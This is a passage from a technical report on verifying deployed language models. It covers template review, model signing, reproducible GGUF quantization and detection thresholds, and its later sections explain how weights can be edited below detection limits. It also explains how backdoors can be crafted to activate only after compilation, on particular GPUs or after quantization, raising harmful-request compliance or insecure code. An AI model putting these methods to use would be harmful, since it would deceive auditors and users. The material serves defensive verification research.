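Honest programs can therefore differ in how they process text as well as in their floating-point results. But a tokenizer mismatch recurs every time the same string is processed, so a developer can trace it to a particular rule or option and fix it. A verifier can require complete agreement for a given model and investigate each exception, without setting a numerical tolerance.

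The second program must use the developer's original files. If both programs load the same tampered vocabulary, they will agree on the wrong answer.

### Can reviewers read every template?

Comparing a template with the developer's original works less well when people have good reasons to change it. Fogel and colleagues note that companies often add their own system prompts, adjust the markers between messages or build in safety rules. They argue that a tool that flagged all of these changes would raise too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale.

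The objection is weaker when a provider has to declare its template, because the verifier can then compare the deployed template with the declared one rather than with the original developer's. A custom template is acceptable if somebody has reviewed it, so reviewers could keep a list of hashes of the templates they have approved.

Such a list seems practical. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. Gemma 4's template is about 250 lines long. If each template took half an hour to review, one person could read them all in about nine months. Many differ only slightly, so the reviewer could often read just the changed lines.

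New templates would need regular review. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, reported about 2,600 templates for January 2026. If the two counts used the same method, the total grew by about 180 a month, which would take the same reviewer roughly two weeks each month to read. Several organisations could share that work, and it would be sensible for at least two people to read each template. The count leaves out templates that companies use privately, so companies would have to submit those for review.

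An approved list should also pair each template's hash with the hash of the model weights it is meant for. ChatBug, an earlier study cited by Fogel and colleagues, found that models can become more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt format differs from the one used in their training. A template that is harmless with one model might therefore weaken another model's safety training.

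### What a model signature proves

Verifiers also need to know that the reference copy came from the developer, and model signing provides evidence of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and puts the hashes in a list. The developer signs the list and publishes the signature as a separate file, so anyone can check their copy against it.

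Developers can sign with an ordinary cryptographic key or with Sigstore, a free service. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, so an attacker has no long-term key to steal. Sigstore records each signature in a public log. Google, which helped develop the model-signing software, recommends Sigstore partly because anyone can search the log for signatures on malicious files.

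Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing on an IBM Granite model. The user signs the model's folder and checks the signature, which passes. The user then deletes a configuration file, and a second check fails. Changing one string in a signed tokenizer.json would also make the check fail.

In this demonstration, the user signs IBM's model with a personal account, and the signature is valid. Anyone can sign a copy of a model, including an attacker who has edited it. A valid signature proves that a particular person or organisation signed those exact files, so users have to know whose signature to expect. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore tells users which email address or certificate they should see. IBM still describes its model signing as experimental.

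*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, describes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign. The developer can claim that a model has a certain hash (an integrity claim), that someone made it by a certain process from certain inputs (a provenance claim), or that it has some other property, such as a benchmark score (a generic property claim). The signature shows who made the claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true. If a developer signs a template that contains a backdoor, the signature will still be valid.

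Some large publishers already sign their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, including the tokenizers and configuration files, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. But Fogel and colleagues point out that GGUF files on Hugging Face generally circulate without signatures or records of how they were made.

### Repackaged files

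A developer's signature on a model doesn't cover copies that somebody else has repackaged. If a volunteer downloads the signed files, quantizes the weights and puts everything into a single GGUF file, that file's hash won't be on the developer's list. The signature therefore can't verify the file, even if the volunteer copied the template and vocabulary perfectly.

CoSAI recommends that anyone who quantizes or otherwise alters a model sign the new version and link the new signature to the original. If a volunteer quantizes the model, their signature would not show that the conversion was honest, so a verifier also needs a manifest for the quantized weights.

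The template and vocabulary are easier to check because quantization doesn't change them. The verifier can download the developer's original text files, check them against the signed list and compare them with the text inside the GGUF file. The list has a separate hash for each file, so the verifier doesn't need to download the original weights. This means the developer's signature can still help check the template and vocabulary, even though it can't verify the whole GGUF file.

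Future signatures might cover templates separately. Fogel and Omer Hofman said in a November 2026 conference talk, listed by the software-security foundation OWASP (2026), that they had proposed adding templates as a signable component to CycloneDX, a standard format for listing what software contains. A repackaged file could then carry the developer's signature for the template and the volunteer's signature for the rest.

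All these signatures cover stored files. Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, that Sigstore's model signatures do not cover the answers a model produces. A host can keep a correctly signed template on disk and start the server with a different one. An attacker with server access can also point the server to a different folder of tokenizer files. CoSAI advises checking signatures immediately before loading a model, and NVIDIA recommends checks while the system is running, but an outside verifier still has to trust whoever runs them.

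### When an honest template changes

Developers sometimes have to correct their templates and tokenizers, and exact matching flags these corrections as well as attacks. For example, developers fixed how llama.cpp handled the tokenizers of Gemma and other models. According to their notes, Gemma models then tokenized almost everything correctly, including HTML tags and repeated spaces, but people had to convert the models again. GGUF files made before the fix no longer matched new ones, even though nobody had tampered with them.

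The list in llama.cpp's maintenance script accepts two hashes for one version of GLM-4, and in a comment next to them a developer asks why there are two. An approved list therefore has to allow more than one hash per model and record the reason for each.

If a developer corrects a template after an audit, the new version may be properly signed, but nobody has evaluated the model with it. The provider can keep the audited version, including its bug, or switch to one the audit doesn't cover. Evaluators can at least read the changed lines and decide which tests to repeat. A fix to how the template formats tool calls might require repeating only the tests that involve tools, while a change to the system message could affect every answer.

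After a flaw in a chat template is fixed, the old version's signature remains valid because the signed files have not changed. A host could keep using the flawed version, by accident or on purpose, and still pass the signature check. Whoever maintains the approved list must therefore remove old versions as well as add new ones.

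## Rebuilding published quantized files

A verifier can compare the template and vocabulary inside a GGUF file with the developer's originals, but to check the quantized weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same result. Liu and Tsai checked whether outsiders could do this for the most downloaded GGUF files. None of the publishers in their sample had recorded everything an outsider would need. In a smaller trial, however, the researchers worked out the missing settings for most of the files and rebuilt their weights exactly.

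### How a quantizer chooses a scale

llama.cpp's usual 4-bit format puts 32 weights in each block, according to ZeroEntropy's *GGUF and the K-Quant Family*, and groups the blocks into superblocks of 256 weights. Each weight's code takes 4 bits, so two fit in one byte, and multiplying a code by its block's scale gives back roughly the original weight. The real format also stores a minimum for each block, which the example below leaves out.

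A block of only three weights, 0.700, 0.098 and 0.242, could be stored as whole-number codes up to 7. The simplest scale is the largest weight divided by the largest code, which is 0.100. One of the 5-bit formats in *ggml quants*, a copy of the quantizer's source code, works much like this. The codes are then 7, 1 and 2, and the rebuilt weights are 0.700, 0.100 and 0.200. The largest weight is exact, but the third is off by 0.042.

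A slightly larger scale would spread the error more evenly. llama.cpp's "k-quant" formats therefore search for the scale d with the smallest total error,

error(d) = Σ_i c_i (x_i − d·q_i)²

where x_i is a weight, q_i is its code, and c_i is a number for how much that weight matters. If all three weights matter equally, two candidate scales compare as follows:

| Scale | Restored weights | Errors | Total squared error |
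|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.700, 0.100, 0.200 | 0, 0.002, 0.042 | 0.001768 |
| 0.103 | 0.721, 0.103, 0.206 | 0.021, 0.005, 0.036 | 0.001762 |

The quantizer should choose 0.103, by a very small margin.

The values of c_i come from a calibration matrix, which llama.cpp calls an importance matrix or "imatrix". The publisher makes it by running the model on sample text and collecting statistics about which weights matter most. If the third weight in the example counted double, the totals would be 0.003532 and 0.003058, and the quantizer would choose a scale of 0.103. A different calibration matrix can therefore lead to different scales.

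### How fused arithmetic changes the scale

The quantizer computes each total by squaring each weight's error and adding the result to a running sum. If the compiler fuses the multiplication and addition so that the chip rounds only once (floating-point contraction), the quantizer can choose a different scale.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. After two weights, the running sum is 0.000004 for the scale of 0.100 and 0.000466 for the scale of 0.103. The last squares to add are 0.001764 and 0.001296, respectively. Without fusing, the computer rounds these squares to 0.00176 and 0.00130, adds each to its running sum, and rounds again. With fusing, it adds the exact squares and rounds only the resulting sums.

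| Arithmetic | Total for 0.100 | Total for 0.103 | Scale chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate operations | 0.00176 | 0.00177 | 0.100 |
| Fused operation | 0.00177 | 0.00176 | 0.103 |

Both computers follow the quantizer's source code correctly, but they write different scales to the file. The codes in this block are 7, 1 and 2 on both computers, though codes in a longer block could differ. For example, a weight of 0.152 is 1.52 times the smaller scale and 1.48 times the larger one, so it would get code 2 on one computer and code 1 on the other. Real quantizers work with about seven digits, which makes such near-ties much rarer, but a model has millions of blocks, so some could still occur.

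Liu and Tsai measured the effect on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers. They quantized the same 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct into four formats on each. Ten repeats with the same program on the same machine always gave the same bytes. The two machines produced different bytes for three of the four formats. They produced the same bytes for Q8_0, an 8-bit format with no scale search.

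The two machines differed because their compilers had different defaults. The Apple compiler fused operations, while the standard x86 build of llama.cpp used a basic instruction set without fused operations. When the researchers turned off fusing with the compiler flag -ffp-contract=off, all four formats matched across the two machines. A llama.cpp contributor had already reported the problem and the fix in July 2026.

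The flag barely reduced quality in the one model and format tested. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 10.744 for 4-bit files made with fusing and 10.750 for those made without it, an increase of 0.06%. The standard error of the difference was nearly as large as the difference.

Other software projects have had the same problem. Parborg (2021), in *Fix automated tests when building with GCC and march=native*, traced test failures in Blender, a 3D graphics program, to fused operations that the compiler had added. Apple's compiler started fusing operations by default in version 14, according to *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour*, an issue report from 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks. This broke a project whose output had to stay bit-exact, and Paulus (2023) fixed it with one line in *added C flag -fft-contract=off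 to disable floating point operation contraction*. Because upgrading a compiler can change its defaults, a build record needs the compiler's version and flags as well as its name.

### What determines the finished file

Besides the weights, the calibration matrix and the build environment, two more inputs affect the finished file. The quantizer copies the tokenizer, template and other metadata into it, and the recipe sets the format of each part of the model. The recipe is easy to overlook because the file's name only appears to specify it. A label such as Q4_K_M refers to a preset that stores most of a model in one 4-bit format and some of it in others. According to documentation from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, a good mixture reduces the error a lot for a small increase in size. Debian's manual page for *llama-quantize* lists options that set the format of the output layer, the token embeddings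 or any other tensor (one of the tables of numbers that make up a model). Publishers can use these to depart from the preset, so two files labelled Q4_K_M can have different recipes.

Benchmarking needs the same information. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running GGUF models on ordinary processors, describes "same model" as too vague when several conversions exist. It recommends recording the file's hash, quantization and tokenizer metadata, along with the compiler and its flags.

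### A census of popular files

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 GGUF repositories most downloaded from Hugging Face in the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. The researchers scored one file from each repository, choosing the Q4_K_M version where there was one. As in Hodgkinson's survey of templates, they fetched only the start of each file.

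Each of the 198 files was checked for two things: whether an outsider could get the full-precision weights and any calibration matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantizer's version and the build environment. None met both conditions. For 148 of them, only the record of the version and environment was missing.

The figure of 148 is generous because it includes repositories whose named base model is public, even when the file holds a fine-tuned version of that model. If the repository itself had to include a full-precision GGUF file, the figure would be 111. The researchers also assumed that a file with no record of a calibration matrix was made without one, although the quantizer has an option to hide that record.

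GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so the metadata alone could only produce a score of zero. The researchers also searched the model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their repositories. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those came from two publishers who use standard templates. None gave the compiler, processor type or contraction setting used for quantization. Sixty cards mentioned platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model.

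Despite the zero, a verifier can rebuild some of these files by guessing the missing settings. If a guess produces identical bytes, the lack of a record doesn't matter, but if the bytes differ, the verifier can't tell a wrong guess from tampering. Liu and Tsai found by trial that guessing works for at least three of the 198 files, but they did not measure how many more it would work for. The environment probably matters for the 154 files that use formats with a scale search. It may not matter for the other 44, which use formats such as Q8_0 or custom formats that Liu and Tsai did not test.

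### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai picked four repositories by bartowski, a publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository includes the full-precision weights and the calibration matrix, and its model card lists the llama.cpp release. They tried to rebuild two files from each repository, one in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0, and compared hashes tensor by tensor. They left out the metadata because that is where the quantizer records the calibration file's path on the publisher's computer.

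This table gives the number of tensors that matched. "Card only" means the rebuild used the named release, the published calibration matrix and the standard preset.

| File | Tensors | Card only, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe, ARM, default | With recipe, ARM, contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
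| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

Using only the card's information, the researchers could completely match just one of the eight files. The main thing missing was the recipe, which specifies the format of each tensor. For the Qwen3.5 models, the publisher had kept some tensors in full 32-bit precision and stored others in more bits than the preset would. The researchers could read the recipe from a deployed file, which lists each tensor's format. With it, they rebuilt seven of the eight files on x86, where the standard build does not fuse operations. For the 0.8B model, using the recipe raised the number of matching quantized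 versions from zero to all 23.

The recipe also mattered for a model from another developer, IBM's Granite-4.2-3b. A rebuild of bartowski's Q4_K_M version matched the published file in 263 of 363 tensors using the card alone, and in all 363 using the recipe.

On the ARM machine, the researchers could rebuild five of the eight files once they had turned contraction off. Two of the other three failed because of a single tensor each. Those tensors contain blocks in which every weight is zero, so the scale is also zero and the quantizer divides zero by zero. ARM and x86 processors convert the result to different codes. The difference doesn't affect the model, because any code times a scale of zero is zero, but it changes the file's hash. A publisher can prevent this mismatch by recording the type of processor, or llama.cpp could always write the same code for such blocks.

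The file that failed everywhere, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, came from an older llama.cpp release. That release compiled the quantizer with the -march=native setting, which makes the compiler use whatever instructions the build machine's processor supports. The researchers tried six combinations of machine, compiler and contraction setting, and at best half the tensors matched the published file. With a smaller model from the same release, four honest rebuilds produced three different results, none of which matched the published file. A verifier with only these results could not tell whether the published file had been produced honestly.

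llama.cpp accepted a partial remedy in January 2025. bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, changed the build so that it no longer uses the setting when somebody asks for a reproducible build. This makes newer quantizers easier to rebuild, but nobody can work out from it which machine made an older file.

The trial started from the publisher's full-precision GGUF file, which is itself a conversion of the developer's weights. Liu and Tsai repeated that conversion for one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the result matched the publisher's file bit for bit. For that model, a verifier can therefore trace the full-precision file back to the developer's weights.

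### Calibration matrices

All the rebuilds used the publisher's own calibration matrix. Liu and Tsai also tried to recompute the matrix for the 0.8B model, using the text linked from the model's card and the llama.cpp release named there. The new matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, with the same token count for each, but the importance values differed in every entry.

Typical values differed from the published ones by only about 0.0055% on both the ARM and the x86 machine. Turning contraction off made no difference on ARM. The two machines' results also differed from each other, so the publisher probably used hardware that adds the numbers in another order. When the researchers quantized the model with their own matrix and kept everything else the same, 141 of the 335 tensors changed.

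A verifier therefore needs the exact calibration file, and the publisher has to include its hash in the list of inputs. But the hash proves only which matrix the publisher used. A dishonest publisher could change the matrix to skew the rounding errors to its advantage, then disclose the altered matrix, and every rebuild would match. Recomputing the matrix would expose large changes, because the result should be very close to an honest matrix. It would not expose changes as small as the ordinary differences between machines, which were enough to alter 141 tensors.

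### How much tampering can hide

If honest rebuilds can differ, a verifier who finds a difference has to judge whether it is innocent. Liu and Tsai studied whether a verifier could use statistics to decide this. They compared files after converting the codes back to weights, and measured each change as a fraction of the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor.

For the 1.5B model in 4-bit form, turning contraction on or off changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who edits a code has to move it by at least one step, which typically changes the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about twenty times as much. Editing fewer weights doesn't make each change smaller. A simple test could therefore count the weights that changed by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

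The number of weights that can pass the 0.1 mark before the test raises an alarm depends on which machines might have made the file. Between the two ARM builds, 0.018% of weights passed the mark, so the test could reliably detect tampering with 0.02% of the weights in a tensor. Between other pairs of untampered builds, up to 0.19% did. A verifier who doesn't know which environment the publisher used has to tolerate the largest of these figures. Someone could then edit up to about 0.2% of the weights at random, or roughly two million in this model, without raising an alarm. With a known pair of environments, the limit falls to about 200,000 edits. The smallest detectable amount of tampering, called the detection floor, rises with every environment that the verifier has to allow for.

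A few large edits by an attacker would pass the count, but a check of the single largest change catches them. No change between a pair of untampered files exceeded 2.36 standard deviations, and moving one code to its farthest value always produced a larger change.

Attackers can also choose where to make their edits. In blocks with small scales, changing a weight by one step stays below the 0.1 threshold. This was true of about 0.43% of the 4-bit weights, and the researchers changed all of them, some 4.7 million, without any of their tests detecting it. These are by nature the edits that alter the weights least. Raising every superblock's scale by 0.5% also went undetected and increased perplexity by only 0.29%. A 2% increase ruined the model and was detected.

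Small edits can do more damage if they all push in the same direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit for a token t is the product of the model's final internal state h and a row of numbers E_t that belongs to that token:

z_t = Σ_i h_i · E_t,i

An attacker who wants the model to choose token t on a certain prompt can run the prompt, read h, and move each number in the row up where h_i is positive and down where it is negative. Each edit then raises t's logit. A thousand edits that each add 0.004 would raise it by 4, which multiplies t's probability relative to any other token's by about 55.

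Liu and Tsai made such an edit using changes of 0.1 standard deviations or less. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". In another test, they changed a factual answer to a token that had ranked tenth. A third attempt, on "two plus two equals", did not change the answer. The edits affected about one in a million of the model's weights, far too few to show up in any of the statistics.

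An exact rebuild would let the verifier detect the same edit immediately, because the edit would change the hash. The researchers therefore use their statistics to measure what an attacker could do undetected, and recommend against relying on them as a defence.

### Checking part of a file

Rebuilding a large model takes time, so a verifier might prefer to rebuild only a random sample. The publisher could arrange the hashes of all the superblocks in a tree and sign the hash at the top. A short chain of hashes would then prove that a particular superblock belongs to the signed file.

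Suppose that the file has N superblocks, the attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier rebuilds k chosen at random. The chance of hitting at least one altered superblock is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This chance is never more than km/N, and never less than 1 − e^(−km/N). To keep it at a fixed level, the verifier has to check a number of superblocks proportional to N/m, so the work grows as the attacker edits fewer of them.

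Liu and Tsai work this out for a model with 7 billion weights, which has about 27 million superblocks. If the attacker altered 100 of them, a verifier who checks 810,000 superblocks, or 3% of the file, has a 95% chance of catching the attack. If the attacker altered just one, the verifier has to check 95% of the file for the same chance. The edit that made the model answer "hot" changed only one token's row. In Qwen2.5-1.5B a row has 1,536 numbers and fills six superblocks, so the verifier would have to rebuild about 39% of the file for a 95% chance of finding the edit.

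Sampling doesn't save much downloading either. The proofs for 810,000 superblocks take up to 0.65 gigabytes. The verifier also needs the original weights for each sampled superblock and has to confirm that they are the audited ones. If the developer signed a single hash for the whole weight file, the verifier has to download the entire file, about 14 gigabytes, to confirm this, and may as well rebuild everything.

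### Manifests, rebuilders and a public log

Under the proposal by Liu and Tsai, the quantizing party's signed manifest for the Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B would contain:

- the hash of the full-precision weights
- the format of each of the 335 tensors
- the hash of the calibration matrix
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata
- the llama.cpp release, the contraction setting and the type of processor

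Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization from the manifest and sign a statement of whether their file matched the published one. They would publish these statements in a public log from which nobody can remove entries undetected. Ordinary users would look up a file's hash in the log instead of rebuilding the file themselves. Debian's rebuilding services do much the same for software packages.

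One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a bad file if every honest rebuild gives the same bytes. A dishonest rebuilder could report a false mismatch, but anyone else could repeat the rebuild and contradict it. If honest rebuilds can differ, neither side of a dispute can prove it is right, which is why the compiler flag matters so much to the proposal.

Existing record formats omit some of what a rebuilder needs. Sharif's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, but nobody can work out from a program's hash how to build an equivalent one for another computer. The draft also allows for an error tolerance in each layer, and the targeted edit would pass such a check. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires the calibration matrix. A tool called ggufpacker comes closer, because it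 packages the inputs to a quantization and publishes evidence that different machines produced the same bytes, although it can't do this for most k-quant files made before the fix.

A developer that quantizes its own models is in the best position to publish a manifest. IBM's *gguf* repository, for example, holds an automated process that converts, tests and publishes the company's Granite models, so the information a manifest needs already passes through one system. For other publishers, the extra work is mostly sharing files they already have.

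Malicious weights that were converted honestly would still produce a match for every rebuilder. This includes weights like those in *Mind the Gap*, which misbehave only after quantization. The results are also limited to llama.cpp's quantizer, which runs on CPUs. Liu and Tsai did not test quantization methods that run on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ, and think these may need evidence from secure hardware instead.

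llama.cpp does not seem to have adopted the deterministic setting yet. The proposal to make it the default was still open in September 2026. llama-cpp-ex, a package for using llama.cpp from the programming language Elixir, keeps a log of changes in llama.cpp, and its entries for builds b11064 to b11957 mention no such setting. These builds are all newer than b10603, the latest that Liu and Tsai tested. The log covers only selected changes, so this is weak evidence. Publishers can already set the flag themselves when they compile the quantizer, or use a recent standard build on an x86 machine, where the quantizer does not fuse operations in the first place.

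## Backdoors that appear only after compilation or quantization

Rebuilding a file can show that somebody converted the audited weights honestly, but even then the conversion can turn a harmless model into a harmful one. Researchers have built models that behave well when tested before compilation or quantization and misbehave afterwards.

Attackers can exploit deep-learning compilers in two ways. They can subvert the compiler so that it adds a backdoor to the models it compiles, or they can publish a model designed so that an unmodified compiler's normal rounding activates a backdoor. Rebuilding works well against a subverted compiler but does not help against a crafted model.

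### A compiler that adds the backdoor

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, applied Thompson's idea to machine learning. They altered TVM, a widely used open-source compiler, so that it adds a small trigger detector to a model. If M is the model, x is the input, and d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the compiled program calculates

output = (1 − d(x)) · M(x) + d(x) · (attacker's output)

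The compiler does not change the weights. When the trigger is absent, the output is exactly what the model would have produced without the backdoor. In tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy.

The trigger for text is a pattern in the positions of a repeated word. The attacker chooses a sequence of ones and zeros, and the backdoor activates if some word appears at every position marked 1 and at none marked 0. In one demonstration, a model that screens text for harmful content flagged a threatening passage containing several "and"s. Adding one comma shifted the later words by one position, which completed the pattern, and the model then classified the passage as harmless. A search of all of Wikipedia found no match for the pattern, so ordinary test data would almost certainly not activate the backdoor.

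An attacker could spread such a backdoor by publishing precompiled models, publishing an altered copy of the compiler, or hiding the backdoor in code contributed for a new chip. Clifford and colleagues looked for the backdoor in a compiled language model with a tool for analysing machine code. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines, in a program several times that size, and they judged that detecting it this way was intractable.

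Most defences against backdoors examine the training data or the weights, and here both are clean. A signature on the compiled model shows only who signed it. Some developers test compilers by changing a model in ways that shouldn't affect its output, then checking that the output stays the same. This finds accidental bugs, but a model with this backdoor would pass the test.

### What an honest compiler changes

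Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether an official, unmodified compiler could introduce a backdoor. Their attack exploits the small rounding differences that appear when a compiler rearranges a model's calculations to make it run faster. One source of these differences is operator fusion, in which the compiler merges several steps of a calculation into one. In the researchers' example, a model calculates

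((0.1 · x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

and the compiler works out the constants in advance, leaving

0.1 · x + 0.2

The two formulas are mathematically equal, but in Python, with x = 1, the original gives 0.30000000000000004. The merged version gives 0.3, because the compiler stores the constant 0.3 − 0.1, which Python rounds to slightly less than 0.2.

The researchers compiled three image-recognition models with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. They ran 100 random images through each model before and after compilation. Compilation always changed at least some of the scores, by less than one part in a million, but never changed the predicted category.

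Chen and colleagues define three kinds of equivalence to describe this result. M(x) stands for the original model's scores on input x, C(x) for the compiled model's scores, and argmax for the category with the highest score.

| Equivalence | Condition | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
| Decision | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | Every possible input |
| Observable decision | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | A finite sample |

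Semantic equivalence guarantees decision equivalence, which in turn guarantees agreement on any sample. Neither implication holds in reverse. All three compilers failed the semantic test but passed the observable one. Testing cannot establish decision equivalence because there are far too many inputs to try.

Agreement on a sample is weak evidence even when nobody is attacking. If two versions disagreed on 3% of inputs, they would still agree on all 100 randomly chosen inputs about one time in twenty. If they disagreed on one input in a million, 100 random inputs would reveal the difference only 0.01% of the time. An attacker can still send that input with every request.

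### Amplifying a rounding error

A difference of one part in a million can change a decision only when two scores are nearly tied, and for most inputs they aren't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a network that magnifies the difference when the input contains a trigger. They split the network at its first activation layer, which in many networks replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

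The attacker designs a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, that pushes some of the values entering this layer above anything a clean image produces. The attacker then runs triggered images through the original and compiled versions of the first part and looks for a threshold that separates the two versions' outputs. Suppose a triggered image gives 1.0000001 in the original and 1.0000004 after compilation, while clean images stay below 1. The attacker adjusts the network to subtract 1.0000002 at this point. The original's value becomes negative, so the layer outputs zero, while the compiled model's value stays just above zero.

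Finally, the attacker trains the rest of the network to choose the attacker's category whenever that small positive signal appears, and to answer correctly otherwise. A compiled program usually lacks the functions needed for training, so the researchers used the original model in its place, since the two produce very close scores.

The tests of the attack covered six image models, with the same three compilers and two hardware platforms. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's category no more often than chance (about 10% of the time with ten categories, for example). After compilation, it did so at least 96.6% of the time, and 100% of the time in most settings. On clean images, the two versions' predictions matched at least 99.9% of the time. Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models scores close to those of clean models, while the scores for a conventional backdoor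 stood out.

The attack also worked about 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that sort text into categories. For Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the trigger was a sentence saying that the comment was only the writer's personal opinion. The six image models each have fewer than 22 million weights, and the study did not test models that generate text.

### Triggers in ordinary models

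Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers in 100 unaltered image models, chosen from the most downloaded on Hugging Face. They adjusted ordinary photographs until the model's top two scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the answer. If it did, they replaced the less important parts of the image with random values, as long as compilation still changed the answer at least 80% of the time. The part that remained was the "natural trigger", and they found one in 31 of the models.

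This shows that compilation can change the decisions of popular models reliably enough for someone to exploit. It does not show that anyone planted a backdoor in them or that ordinary photographs cause errors. The researchers had to search for images on which categories were nearly tied, and compilation changed the answer only between those categories, whereas a planted backdoor can force a category of the attacker's choice. The triggers are also large. In one example, 25,373 pixels could take random values, which would leave about half of a standard 224-by-224 image fixed. The other 69 models are not proven safe, because the search may have missed their triggers.

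### The GPU as the trigger

An attacker can exploit rounding without a special compiler, because different GPUs add numbers in different orders. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image models so that a chosen image received one label on one GPU and another on a different GPU. They retrained the model to bring the image's top two scores close to a tie. They then either reordered some of the weights, which changes the order of addition but not the mathematical result, or flipped five bits in the weights, until the two GPUs produced different labels.

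Across five NVIDIA GPU configurations and three models, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on average in 32-bit arithmetic. The exception was one model on an A100 and a partitioned A100, which produced bit-identical results and so left no difference to exploit. In most cases the researchers could also restrict the wrong answer to a single GPU. A company that tests a model on its development machines could therefore miss a fault that appears only in production.

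This attack is narrower than the compiler attack because it targets particular images chosen in advance. Its success rate fell as the researchers targeted more images in one model. Changing the batch size stopped some backdoors but barely affected others. Running the 32-bit models in mixed precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%.

### Quantization as the trigger

Quantization changes weights far more than compilation does, so it gives attackers more opportunity to hide a backdoor. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) showed how attackers can exploit quantization in models that generate text. The paper assumes an attacker who can study the quantizer but not change it, and who has no control over the model after publishing it.

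The attack depends on many different weights rounding to the same code. With evenly spaced codes and a scale s, every weight w that satisfies

s · (q − ½) < w < s · (q + ½)

receives code q. If the scale is 0.02, any weight between 0.13 and 0.15 becomes code 7. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out this interval for every weight. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well again, pushing any weight that leaves its interval back to the edge. The largest weight in each block sets the scale, so the attacker keeps it fixed. The finished model is harmless in full precision and quantizes to exactly the same malicious model as before.

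GGUF's k-quant formats are harder to attack because the quantizer searches for a scale that suits the whole block, which makes exact intervals impractical to calculate. *Mind the Gap* uses narrower intervals, running from each weight to its quantized value. Weights kept within these intervals may not all keep the same codes, but enough do for the attack to work. An honest volunteer usually quantizes the model to GGUF and uploads the result.

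The table shows how often three models wrote code in which a scanner found no security flaw. The first two rows come from Egashira and colleagues and the third from *Mind the Gap*.

| Model and format | Original model | Crafted model, full precision | Crafted model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b, 8-bit | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Phi-2, 8-bit | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K_M | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |

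In full precision, the crafted models wrote safer code than the originals, so an evaluator who tested only the published weights might have recommended them. General ability changed little. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.7% in full precision to 64.6% after quantization.

The same method can change other behaviour. A crafted Llama-3.1-8B mentioned McDonald's in 0.6% of answers at full precision and 86.9% after quantization to Q4_K_M. A crafted Llama-3.2-1B complied with 4.3% of harmful requests before quantization and 92% after it. More recent attacks are stronger. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly to widen the gap between harmful and harmless answers. They reported success rates of up to 97.7% for harmful requests and 92.4% for inserted advertisements.

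All these attacks have the same structure as the compiler attack by Chen and colleagues. The developer's file is malicious but looks harmless, and the conversion is faithful, so a rebuild reproduces the backdoor exactly. A signed manifest doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because every statement in it is true.

### What a second compiler can find

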